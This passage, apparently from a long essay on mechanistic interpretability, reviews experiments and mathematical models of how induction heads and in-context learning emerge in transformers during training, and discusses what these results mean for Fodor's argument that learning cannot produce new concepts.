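| 128 | 131,072 | 170 million | 1,300 |
| 512 | 524,288 | 407 million | 780 |

With the large batch, the model needs almost nine times as much text but fewer than a third as many updates. Doubling the batch size doubles the text used for each update, which makes the direction of the update more reliable. But it reduces the number of updates needed by only about 23%, so the total amount of text goes up by about 55%. The figure of 2.5 billion tokens therefore depends on the batch size, and the same network trained on the same text could form induction heads much earlier or later.

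Model size made no significant difference to when the circuit formed, which agrees with what Olsson and colleagues saw, even though larger networks have more heads that could take on each role. The timing is apparently limited by how much information about the text the updates have delivered, and 50 million parameters already provide enough capacity for the circuit. Size could still have an effect that the study did not detect, and the largest models that Aoyama and colleagues included are small by current standards.

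The fit is very good, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed values over a range from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with two more random seeds, the emergence points hardly moved. But the correlation was measured on the same runs that supplied the formula's constants, and the fit may not transfer to other setups. The models of Olsson and colleagues provide a rough test. They had a context size of 8,192 and took in about a million tokens per update, which implies a batch of about 128 sequences. For these values the formula gives about 370 million tokens, but the small models changed at 1 to 3 billion. The comparison is loose, because Aoyama and colleagues date the very beginning of the rise, and because the small steps at the start of Olsson and colleagues' training probably delayed it. Still, the formula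 is off by a factor of about three or more on these models, so it has so far been shown to hold only within one family of setups, and "law", the word Aoyama and colleagues use, seems a little strong.

Aoyama and colleagues also tested what the text must contain for induction heads to form. Models with a context size of 16 or less never formed them, presumably because so few word pairs recur within 16 tokens. The researchers then generated artificial text from the statistics of real word pairs, separately controlling how often an earlier token came up again and how reliably its earlier successor then followed. They trained 60 models on different combinations of the two. Induction heads formed when repeated tokens made up 10% of positions and their earlier successors followed 90% of the time, but not when the two numbers were swapped, although tokens that complete a repeated pair make up 9%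 of the text in both cases.

This result is further evidence that gradient descent does not work like a trigger in Fodor's sense. In the swapped case, the network saw many repeated tokens but did not learn to copy their old successors, which would usually have been the wrong prediction. It formed the circuit only where the text supported the rule. Fodor could still object that the network is only responding to what reduces its loss, and that usefulness is different from evidence.

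### Whether the jump comes from the measure

An ability can seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score it. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2022 Wei and colleagues listed abilities that emerge abruptly as language models grow, and that in 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. For example, a model might score a point on a question only if it gets all ten tokens of the answer right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a point is $p^{10}$.

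| Chance of each token being right | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The last column shows no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise, although the model was improving steadily throughout. According to Barez and colleagues, the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases, and an ability can appear or disappear when researchers score the same task differently. The metric does not explain all of them, because later studies found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations during a single training run.

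The phase change is one of the cases where a jump remains under measures that can register gradual progress. Loss in nats improves with every increase in the probability of the right token, and the prefix-matching score is an average of attention weights that can take any value from 0 to 1. Both changed abruptly. Aoyama and colleagues also compared four measures on the same models: the prefix-matching score, which measures where a head attends; a related score, which measures how far the head's output favours the right token; the right token's rank among the model's 50,257 options; and accuracy, which counts only the cases where the right token ranks first. All four jumped at about the same time, with accuracy slightly later than the rest. That delay is the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described, since accuracy stays at zero even as a token moves from last place to second. Here the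 effect makes the jump appear slightly later but doesn't create it.

The in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, so it can go up because a model predicts the 500th token better or because it predicts the 50th token worse. Olsson and colleagues saw the second kind of increase when they switched off certain heads in small models. They therefore looked at how the loss falls along the whole length of a text. Before the phase change, the loss largely stopped improving at around token 50, and afterwards it went on falling. This result doesn't depend on the choice of two positions, but it doesn't explain why the score stays at 0.4 nats in all the models, from those with two layers to those with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage arises in the first ten tokens. Reducing the loss by 0.4 nats is presumably harder when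 it is already lower, so the same score may come from different mechanisms in different models.

A continuous measure can also rise steeply while the quantity it depends on grows at a steady rate. Attention weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates the scores. Suppose that, in a text of 100 tokens, the score at the right position grows steadily during training and all the other scores stay at zero. The attention on the right position is then 1% at a score of 0, 7% at 2, 36% at 4, 80% at 6 and 97% at 8, so most of the rise happens between scores of 2 and 6.

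I would say the jump in attention is not an artefact, if an artefact is something that the experimenter's choice of scoring introduces. The softmax is part of the network, and later layers receive the average it produces. At 7%, that average is mostly noise from the other 99 tokens. The rapid change in what the network can use and the steady growth of the score are both real.

Barez and colleagues review other studies with similar findings. In controlled settings, many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produces the sharp transition. In small networks that learn modular arithmetic, performance on new problems stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply, but the circuit responsible for the improvement grows steadily throughout the flat period.

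Suddenness is therefore weaker evidence of a new capacity than it seems, because a network could build an entirely new representation gradually or suddenly start using one it already had. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know whether the parts of the circuit were in place before the jump, which we can't determine from the shape of the curve.

### The function persists while the heads change

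Olsson and colleagues followed induction heads through the phase change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form* (Xu, 2026) tested whether the heads that form then keep performing induction later in training. It used three public models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, each with about a billion active parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Xu examined up to ten checkpoints of each model, using sequences of random tokens that contained one pair A B and ended with a second A. A head passed the test if it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as it would if its attention were spread evenly.

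In all three models, some heads passed within the first 2% or so of training. By then, about two-thirds of the heads that would pass at the end of training had already done so. But when Xu retested every head at each checkpoint, some heads joined the set late in all three models, and some strong early heads dropped out in Pythia and OLMoE. The numbers below are multiples of the attention a token would get if attention were spread evenly.

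| Model | Head | When the circuit formed | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | layer 5, head 7 | 164 | about 50 |
| Pythia | layer 7, head 0 | below 50 | 113 |
| OLMoE | layer 7, head 15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | layer 6, head 1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE | layer 9, head 8 | 25 | 165 |
| OLMo | layer 12, head 8 | 1 | 56 |

Xu also compared the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any passed with the heads that passed at the last checkpoint. Of all the heads in either set, only about a third were in both. Unlike the others, OLMo gained heads without losing any. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had stopped behaving like induction heads altogether.

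Xu then switched off the heads that had dropped out, to see whether the models still relied on them. In Pythia, removing them when the circuit had just formed lowered accuracy on the test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no difference. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that attend mainly to the first token of any text. In OLMoE, the head in layer 6 had switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, much more than removing random heads from the same layer did. This behavior is the first step of the alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, so the head may have moved from one role in induction to another. Xu's results fit that reading, though only OLMoE had heads that changed in this way. The results also mean that a test for induction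 heads alone misses some of the components that induction depends on.

Xu concludes that the capability is stable and only its implementation changes. The evidence that the implementation changes is stronger than the evidence that the capability is stable. At the end of training, the models got only 4 or 5% of the test items right. The drop of about 10 points in the early checkpoints implies that accuracy was at least 10% then, so performance on this test seems to have fallen by half or more. A mature model may reasonably give little weight to a single coincidence in random text, and the test may be a poor guide to how models handle ordinary prose. But the results show only that some heads with the right attention pattern persist. Xu also trained each model only once, and expects that another run would replace different heads.

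If the result holds up, it affects what we should say the network acquired. If we identified the new capacity with particular heads, we would have to say that OLMoE lost it and gained another, even though the attention test shows no sign of an interruption. It seems better to attribute the capacity to the network as a whole. This would not surprise a philosopher who thinks of representations in terms of their role, since on that view different components can play the same role at different times.

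### What a series of checkpoints can establish

Comparing checkpoints can show that a network came to compute a function it had not computed before, a claim Fodor had no reason to dispute. The comparison does not show what caused the change or which parts of the circuit existed before it.

Olsson and colleagues take seriously the possibility that induction heads and better in-context learning share another cause. At the phase change, a model might be learning in general how to pass information from a head in one layer to a head in another. Induction heads need this, and so would many other mechanisms that could improve predictions late in a text. This possibility is hardest to exclude in larger models, which have more heads, and so more room for such mechanisms, but the fewest checkpoints. It would also change the philosophical question, because the network would first gain the ability to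 combine its parts and then use it to build induction. This ability would be closer to the OR that the learner in the dax example has from the start.

Switching off heads in a trained model can show that the model depends on them at that checkpoint, but as Barez and colleagues note, it can't show that their formation caused the ability to develop. Xu found that some of the heads carrying the ability at the end of training began to do so only after it had appeared, and that in two of the three models, some of the heads that first carried it no longer did. Olsson and colleagues went further by changing the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, and in-context learning then appeared earlier as well.

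The most important question for the dispute with Fodor is whether previous-token heads existed long before any induction head used their output, but the public checkpoints are too far apart to tell. Xu's sample has no Pythia checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and induction heads and a large group of previous-token heads both appear at 6.3 billion. For OLMo, Xu dates previous-token heads to the point when there were 30 of them, long after induction had begun, but an induction circuit needs only one.

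One measurement hints at earlier preparation. For each head, Xu measured roughly how many independent directions its outputs spread across on the test sequences. In the head that became Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. At that point the head paid less attention to the right token than an even spread would have given it, and it did not pass the induction test until 6.3 billion tokens. Xu treats the measure as a sign of specialised computation of any kind, so it doesn't show whether the early activity was a first version of the induction circuit or an unrelated computation that later disappeared.

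## Experiments that intervene in training

The parts of an induction circuit develop together in an ordinary training run, so it is hard to tell from checkpoints whether one part had to develop before another could. Experimenters can test this by supplying one part ready-made while the network learns the rest, or by changing the training text. These experiments take many training runs, so most use very small networks.

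### A task that memory cannot solve

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the images. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the right answer is 0. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so remembering A's label from an earlier sequence didn't help. With 50 characters and five labels there were 78,400 different training sequences, and a full run took about seven minutes on a laptop.

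Guessing among five labels gives 20% accuracy. The network soon did better than that and stayed at 50% for a while, with a loss of 0.69 nats. It had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence, and it tended to give each half the probability. Then the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. At the same time, heads in the second layer began to attend much more to the correct label than to the other one.

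To check that the network had learned a general rule, the researchers tested it on 100 characters it had never seen. They also held back a fifth of the possible pairs of labels during training, although each label appeared in other pairs. The network succeeded on both tests, which it could not have done by memorising sequences.

During the plateau at 50%, the network split its prediction between the two labels in the sequence. To do this, it had to carry the identity of those labels from earlier positions to the last one, so it could already copy crudely. Some of this copying probably happened outside the later induction heads. When the researchers blocked the direct effect of the first-layer heads on the output, the loss increased at early checkpoints, but at the end of training accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

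### Any head could learn the job

By the end of training, the second-layer heads were largely duplicating each other's work. Switching off any one of them made almost no difference, except for head 3, whose removal lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, to about 98%. Accuracy was also about 98% when the researchers switched off every second-layer head except head 3. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and these were also partly interchangeable.

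Singh and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout training, once for each head. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, though later than the full network. Head 3, the strongest in the full network, also learned fastest on its own. Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was the third slowest alone, so the presence of head 3 may have helped it.

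This counts against the idea that one particular head was already set to become an induction head before training. The random starting weights gave head 3 an advantage, but any of the eight heads could become one.

### Supplying part of the circuit

The same study introduced clamping, which holds part of a network's activity at a chosen value throughout training while gradient descent adjusts everything else. The idea comes from optogenetics, a neuroscience technique for precisely controlling selected neurons in living brains.

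Singh and colleagues split the induction circuit into separate operations, from attending to the previous token to copying the label to the output. They then clamped different combinations of these operations in a network with only head 3 in its second layer.

Inserting a trained first layer from another network worked poorly. A new second layer learned much faster when the inserted layer came from a network with the same random starting weights than when it came from one with different starting weights. Each network apparently learns its own code for the previous token, and the starting weights favour some codes over others.

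The researchers therefore set the activity directly. They supplied the first layer for the sequence A 0 B 1 A by computing the induction head's attention as if its input were A A 0 B A, where the second, third and fourth positions each hold the preceding token from the original sequence. They supplied the matching by fixing the head's attention at 100% on the correct label. They supplied the copying by using the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the output scores for those labels.

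| Supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Close to a smooth curve |
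| First layer and matching | Smooth curve |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop in loss comes from the interaction of three subcircuits: the first layer, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. The network learns each one more or less smoothly once the other two are in place. Earlier work focused on matching and often treated copying as easy. But copying helps little while the head attends equally to both labels, and better matching has little effect until the label the head attends to influences the output. Simple equations for interacting parts produce the same plateau and drop.

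Different changes in the data also slow different subcircuits. Increasing the number of characters delayed the drop, and clamping showed that it slowed matching but not copying. Increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay the formation of induction heads in language models.

The first-layer result is the most relevant to the dispute with Fodor. Supplying a ready-made code for the previous token made the drop take less than half as long. It should have saved little time if the network had already had a usable code during the plateau. Supplying only the attention to the previous token saved almost no time, so the delay apparently came from learning to write the result in a form that the second layer could use, and learning to use it, rather than from looking back one position.

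This evidence is only suggestive, because the supplied code was easier to read than a natural one. The clamp kept the codes for the previous and current tokens separate, whereas an ordinary network adds them together in one vector.

Clamping also shows why tests on saved checkpoints can mislead. When the researchers corrected the matching in each checkpoint of an ordinary run to measure how well the network could copy by then, copying seemed to emerge in a sudden jump of its own. With perfect matching throughout training, it developed smoothly. In the ordinary run, copying could not develop until matching had, so its sudden emergence was not evidence of how hard it was to learn.

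### Correcting attention one checkpoint early

The best experimental support for the view that the phase change puts existing abilities to new use comes from real language models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the public Pythia models, using ten training runs for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each prompt, they found the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was correct, then went back to the checkpoint before it.

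They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded every head's attention map, the weights each position gave to earlier positions. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replaced one head's map at a time with that head's map from the later checkpoint, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. After discarding heads that were turning into attention sinks, they replaced the maps of the 16 heads with the largest effect all at once. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and replacing fewer maps closed less of it.

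They describe the same procedure for three main tasks. In pattern completion, the model has to continue a numbered list. In indirect object identification, it has to identify which of two people in a sentence is the recipient of an action. The third task, in-context repetition, is induction itself. After seeing "atten" followed by "tion", the model has to predict "tion" when "atten" appears again. In a further copying task, the model had to finish a string it had already seen once. Two of the influential heads in this task had changed from nearly uniform attention to a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern.

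Everything in the corrected network except the attention maps came from the earlier checkpoint, so the earlier weights determined what information each head moved and how that information affected the prediction. Once the heads attended to the right places, these weights could already carry the right token forward and raise its probability. The copying half of the circuit was therefore in place, or nearly so, before it was visible in the model's behavior.

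The result is much weaker evidence about the other half, finding where to attend. To produce an attention map that points at "tion", the later checkpoint had to match the second "atten" with the first and move one token on. The patch supplied the outcome of this matching for one prompt, and a different prompt would need a different map. A network that did not represent "the token before this one was A" could therefore pass the test, as long as it could copy from the token it attended to. Finding that token is what makes a head an induction head, and the origin of this ability is in dispute, but the patch does the finding for the network.

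Practical limits also restrict how far back in training the result applies. After the 512th update, the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, and the checkpoint just before an ability appears may already contain a partly formed circuit. A network with random weights would presumably gain nothing from the right attention map, because nothing would connect what its heads read to its predictions. In the clamping experiments, networks given perfect matching from the start still had to learn to copy.

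Another weakness is that Baherwani and colleagues selected the heads by their effect on the same single prompt. When they compared different prompts for the copying task in the 410-million-parameter model, two prompts shared on average about 6 of their 16 heads. That is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but in one of the seven runs the overlap was only 2 heads.

The timing of the abilities varied widely between runs. Some small models never solved the copying task, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did, and larger models tended to solve it earlier. Aoyama and colleagues, however, found that model size had no effect on when induction heads appear. The two results are compatible if ranking the right token first requires more than forming the attention pattern, which seems likely in a small model with many other influences on its output.

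Baherwani and colleagues also intervened during training, on artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern. In one task, each output depended on particular bits of the input. When eight of the sixteen bits were relevant, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased every head's attention scores towards the right positions, the network learned the task in under 1,000 steps. This is good evidence that finding where to attend can be the slow part. But the right positions were the same in every sequence, and the researchers warn that patterns that depend on the content of the text, as induction does, may behave differently.

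In a last experiment, they trained models with 160 million parameters first on artificial data, either nested brackets or the output of cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed rules), and then on ordinary text. These models tended to develop in-context repetition earlier. For the cellular automata, they reset the token codes before the switch, so the models could not have carried over knowledge of particular tokens. Attention patterns learned in another domain might have helped the circuit form earlier, but with four runs per condition the evidence is thin.

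### Which training text builds the circuit

Another way to intervene is to change the training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much individual pieces of training text contributed to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used an influence function, which approximates what would happen if one piece of text counted slightly more in training. Here it estimates how much more strongly a given head would promote the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence.

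Such estimates can be wrong, so the researchers checked them by retraining the models. When they ignored the gradients from the most influential pieces of text, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. When they duplicated those pieces, the heads formed sooner. Removing or adding the same amount of randomly chosen text had no comparable effect. The influential pieces were highly repetitive and included XML files, LaTeX documents, database entries and strings of junk like "AczgAczgAczg".

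The influential text was spread evenly over training, not clustered around the time when the induction heads appeared. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential pieces from the window in which the heads formed, updates 1,400 to 1,500, with influential pieces from earlier or later, and these worked about as well. When they masked a random 95% of the training samples in the window, the induction score still rose noticeably. The rise therefore needs neither a particular text nor a large share of the text available at that moment, though the circuit may not have reached its normal strength on a twentieth of the data. The masking result also fits the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, in which the number of updates needed depends only weakly on how much text goes into each.

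Chen and colleagues infer that the circuit develops by steady accumulation and that influential text speeds this up. In the deletion and duplication experiments, the heads ended up with similar scores whatever the treatment, and no small set of examples was necessary.

Like Aoyama and colleagues' results with artificial text, this counts against triggering in Fodor's sense, because in each of the influential texts, what followed a token earlier is a good guide to what follows it now. Even a meaningless string like "AczgAczgAczg" is excellent evidence that copying predicts the next token.

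The researchers also had a language model extract the patterns in the influential text and write programs to generate more text like it. Adding this synthetic text raised the smallest model's induction score from 0.43 to 0.49 at the end of the training interval. The largest model's score rose from 0.51 to 0.56 with patterns identified using the smallest model, but only to 0.52 with patterns identified using the largest model itself. The effect apparently depended on the structure of the text, regardless of its subject.

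Deleting influential training text also weakened in-context learning, and adding more such text strengthened it, matching the changes in the induction heads. This is better evidence for a causal link than the matching timing that Olsson and colleagues observed, because here the experimenters caused the change. But repetitive text could also teach a model other ways of using its context, and Chen and colleagues admit that hidden common causes remain possible.

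Their method counts only the influence that text has through the induction head's own weights, not its influence through the previous-token heads that feed it. They ran the same experiments separately on previous-token heads and got similar results, but this does not show how the two parts of the circuit came to work together, which is what matters for the philosophical question.

### Partial solutions on the way

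Some networks pass through several partial solutions before they learn induction. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each sequence used two or three possible tokens and had its own randomly chosen probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

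Suppose the tokens are 1 and 2, and the network has read 1 2 1 2 1 2 1. A network that ignores the sequence gives the next token a 50% chance of being 2. One that counts single tokens gives 43%, because three of the seven tokens so far are 2s. For one that counts pairs, the best estimate is 80%, because 2 has followed 1 all three times but three cases are too few for certainty.

A two-layer transformer went through these strategies in that order. Its loss fell quickly at first, stayed for a long time near the loss achievable by counting single tokens, and then dropped abruptly to nearly the best possible value. By then the attention in both layers matched the standard induction circuit. A one-layer transformer's loss never dropped a second time. On a harder version, where the next token depended on the two before it, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages.

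Edelman and colleagues tested whether learning to count single tokens helps or hinders learning to count pairs. They trained networks on chains in which the frequencies of single tokens carried no information. These networks learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain, so the simpler solution seems to have delayed the better one. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the study assumes unlimited training data and does not test how well the networks perform on chains drawn from a different distribution.

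Edelman and colleagues also found that, in a simplified model, the second layer moved towards its final weights before the first layer did. Initially the first layer passes on an even blend of all the tokens so far, and the second layer learns to match the current token against this blend. Only then does it help for the first layer to sharpen the blend until the previous token dominates. The evidence for this order in the actual transformers is less clear. If this order holds, the layer that reads the previous-token code begins to form before that code is properly in place, so the network is not finding a new use for an old representation.

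A related experiment used a task that copying can't solve. For example, when a prompt pairs France with Paris and Spain with Madrid and then gives Japan, the answer isn't in the prompt, so a model has to work out that the task is to name capitals. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, built an artificial version with three tasks, each assigning different labels to the same 64 classes of item. Each prompt gave four labeled items from one task, followed by an item to label.

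Accuracy rose in three steps, with a different pattern of attention at each. At 30 to 40%, the network attended only to the last item and in effect guessed which task it was in. At about 75%, it also attended to the labels in the prompt, ignoring which items they belonged to. This helped because some labels make one task more likely than another. At 100%, the first layer joined each label to the item before it, much as a previous-token head would, and the second layer used the result.

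The measures of joining in the first layer and reading in the second rose together at the start of the last phase. This timing suggests that a code and its reader can develop together. The public checkpoints of large models are too sparse to provide this kind of evidence. But the result comes from a toy network on a different task, and the measures track only where heads attend, so a faint version of the code could have existed earlier.

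With several heads per layer, the steps in accuracy became less visible because different heads could specialise at the same time. But Minegishi and colleagues still found abrupt changes in the attention patterns of individual circuits. So a smooth loss curve in a large model does not rule out sudden changes inside it.

### An ability that fades

In-context learning can also disappear after it has emerged. Some of the researchers behind the clamping experiments studied this earlier in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They used a similar task with images of characters and labels, but kept each character's label the same throughout training. The network could therefore solve the task either by copying the label from a matching example in the sequence or by memorising each character's label.

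Two tests distinguished copying from memory. In the first, the characters were randomly labeled 0 or 1, labels they had never had in training, so only copying could help. In the second, the sequence contained no matching example, so only memory could help. Performance on the copying test rose early in training and then gradually declined, while performance on the memory test slowly improved. The training loss fell the whole time. An earlier experiment with the same settings did not show the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million.

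Deeper networks showed the same decline. More character classes slowed it, as did longer vectors in the residual stream. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it, and the memorised labels tended to fade instead.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the two solutions, copying and memorisation, compete for space in the residual stream. Longer vectors reduced the fading but did not consistently improve copying in networks trained on copying alone, which suggests that they helped by reducing competition. The penalty also helped when it applied only to the parts of the network that probably store memories, but not when it applied only to the attention layers. It is less certain why memorisation eventually replaces copying. Singh and colleagues conjecture that attention never puts quite all its weight on the matching example, so memorised labels can bring the loss slightly lower.

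*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which the two strategies both compete and cooperate. In its experiments, in-context learning persisted when the matching example in the sequence was identical to the one the network had to label. The 2023 study used 20 drawings of each character, so the match was usually only approximate. The newer result fits the conjecture that imperfect matching leads the network to favour memory.

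The decline suggests that the copying circuit itself weakened, not just that the network stopped relying on it. The copying test counted only the scores for the labels 0 and 1, and neither label had been paired with the test characters in training, so memorised labels could not simply outscore a copied one. A Fodorian could compare the network to a learner who drops a hypothesis she can still express. But the comparison holds only if the network keeps something with the content of the dropped rule, and having an architecture that could relearn the rule is not enough.

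Singh and colleagues did not inspect individual heads in these runs, and they name induction heads only as a likely mechanism. They also did not test large language models, but they suggest that the decline may come later in those models because natural text has many rare words that a model has little chance to memorise.

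## Mathematical models of the sudden drop in loss

In the clamping experiments, each part of the induction circuit developed smoothly once the others were in place, but in an ordinary run the loss stayed flat and then dropped. Singh and colleagues explain the difference with a small mathematical model that extends one Jermyn and Shlegeris published in 2022. No quantity in the model changes suddenly, but three of them have to be multiplied together to give the right answer, and gradient descent adjusts all three at once.

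### A product of three factors

Singh and colleagues use three vectors, but single numbers show the same effect. Let $a$ stand for how well the first layer passes on the previous token, $b$ for how well the induction head matches tokens, and $c$ for how well it copies. A value of 0 means that the part is missing, and 1 means that it works perfectly. The circuit's output is the product, and the loss depends on how far the product falls short of 1:

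$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

If $t$ is training time, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

and the equations for $b$ and $c$ have the same form. While $b$ and $c$ are small, $a$ grows slowly, however much the finished circuit would reduce the loss. If all three factors start at 0.1, they stay equal, and their common value $x$ grows at the rate $x^2(1-x^3)$.

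| Time | Each factor | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.49 |
| 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.47 |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.38 |
| 8.9 | 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.22 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.04 |

The factors take 8.1 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.5, while the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. They reach 0.9 after another 1.4 units, when the loss is 0.04. Each factor has doubled by time 5, but the loss has fallen by less than 2%. A researcher who could measure $a$ directly would see steady progress throughout the plateau.

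Fixing some of the factors at 1 has the same effect as clamping. With $c$ fixed, the other two take 1.7 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.5 and 1.3 more to reach 0.9, so the plateau is much shorter. With $b$ and $c$ both fixed, the equation becomes $da/dt = 1 - a$. The plateau disappears because $a$ grows fastest at the beginning, and $a$ goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units.

The length of the plateau depends on the starting values. If all three factors start at 0.01 instead of 0.1, they need about 98 units to reach 0.5, but the rise from there to 0.9 still takes 1.4. If they start at exactly 0, they never move, because the rate for each factor contains the product of the other two. This is a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but a small push in the right direction leads to lower loss. Singh and colleagues prove that the plateau in their model comes from a saddle point.

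The model explains the shape of the loss curve, but Singh and colleagues assumed the product of factors and did not derive it from a transformer's weights. A product of two or four factors would also give a plateau and a drop. The evidence that induction has three factors comes from the clamping experiments.

### Nineteen directions in weight space

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives a similar model from a simplified transformer. The network reads $N$ item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. The items, labels and position codes are random vectors, redrawn for every sequence, so the network has nothing to memorise. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an output layer. If each vector has 16 entries, the network has 7,168 weights.

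The researchers prove that training changes these weights in only 19 directions, however long the vectors are. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item and label vectors in the same way gives data exactly as likely as the original, so the rotation can't affect the average gradient. The only matrices unaffected by every rotation are multiples of the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. A block of weights that compares items with items can therefore change only in its overall strength. Blocks that compare positions can have one more term, a fixed rule $M$ that connects the position code of an item to that of its label. The three weight matrices have 3 + 12 + 4 = 19 free strengths in total. The weights start at zero, which already has this form, and every update preserves it.

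The proof assumes that each update uses the average gradient over all possible data, whereas ordinary training uses a batch at a time. When the researchers trained the network on batches of 512 sequences, the weights still ended up with the predicted structure. Only three of the 19 strengths grew large:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, which is the job of a previous-token head.
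- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label whose first-layer output matches it.
- $\gamma$ copies the label that the second layer retrieved to the output.

When training could change only these three strengths, the circuit formed in almost the same way but slightly earlier, so the other 16 were apparently unnecessary.

If the item vectors are also at right angles to one another and the queried pair always comes last, the loss has an exact formula in $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $N$. For ten pairs it gives these values:

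| Previous-token strength $\alpha$ | Matching strength $\beta$ | Copying strength $\gamma$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.03 |

As in the product model, each part of this network achieves little without the others. But it can learn starting from exactly zero, because an attention head whose scores are all equal still returns the average of its inputs, and that average includes a small contribution from the correct label.

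### The order of arrival

The researchers count a strength as having emerged when it exceeds ½, and they prove that the three strengths always emerge in the same order: copying, matching, previous-token attention. Copying emerges first because the untrained attention layers return an average that includes the right label, so copying that average to the output reduces the loss a little from the start. Once copying works, attending to the right label reduces the loss further. The second layer can begin to find that label because the untrained first layer has already mixed a weak signal from the earlier tokens into it. Strengthening that signal helps only after the second layer has begun to use it, so previous-token attention emerges last.

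At first, the second layer reads the trace as something closer to "this item occurred somewhere earlier" than "this item came immediately before". The more specific meaning develops as the first layer's attention sharpens. The second layer can start this way because in the proof the queried pair is always last, so its label is the only one after the queried item. If the queried pair could come anywhere, later labels would carry the trace too, and the trace in the right label would be only slightly stronger than in the next one.

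Approximate solutions of the equations show how long each strength takes to pass ½:

| Pairs in the context | Copying | Matching | Previous-token attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 105 | 180 |
| 20 | 14 | 400 | 700 |

Doubling the number of pairs doubles the time for copying and roughly quadruples the time for the other two. The researchers prove that the total time grows in proportion to $N^2$.

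The threshold of ½ is convenient for the proof, but the sudden drop in loss comes somewhat after it is crossed. With ten pairs, the loss at time 180 is still about 0.94. By the same approximate calculation, it falls from above 0.9 to below 0.5 between about 220 and 250. The theorem therefore gives the time when the slow preparation ends.

Bietti and colleagues analysed a similar case, with a single trigger character and a loss computed only at that character's second appearance. They also analysed the output weights first, then the matching weights, then the previous-token weights, but they chose that order themselves, so the agreement adds little support to the theorem.

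The result on context length seems to contradict the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models, in which longer sequences reduce the number of updates needed. This is likely because the simplified task involves one prediction per sequence, so extra pairs only add distractions. In ordinary text, every extra token also adds a prediction, and a longer text contains more repetitions to learn from. The quadratic law probably describes the extra training needed to search among more candidates, which is one of several effects of longer contexts in a real model.

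### Circuits that compete

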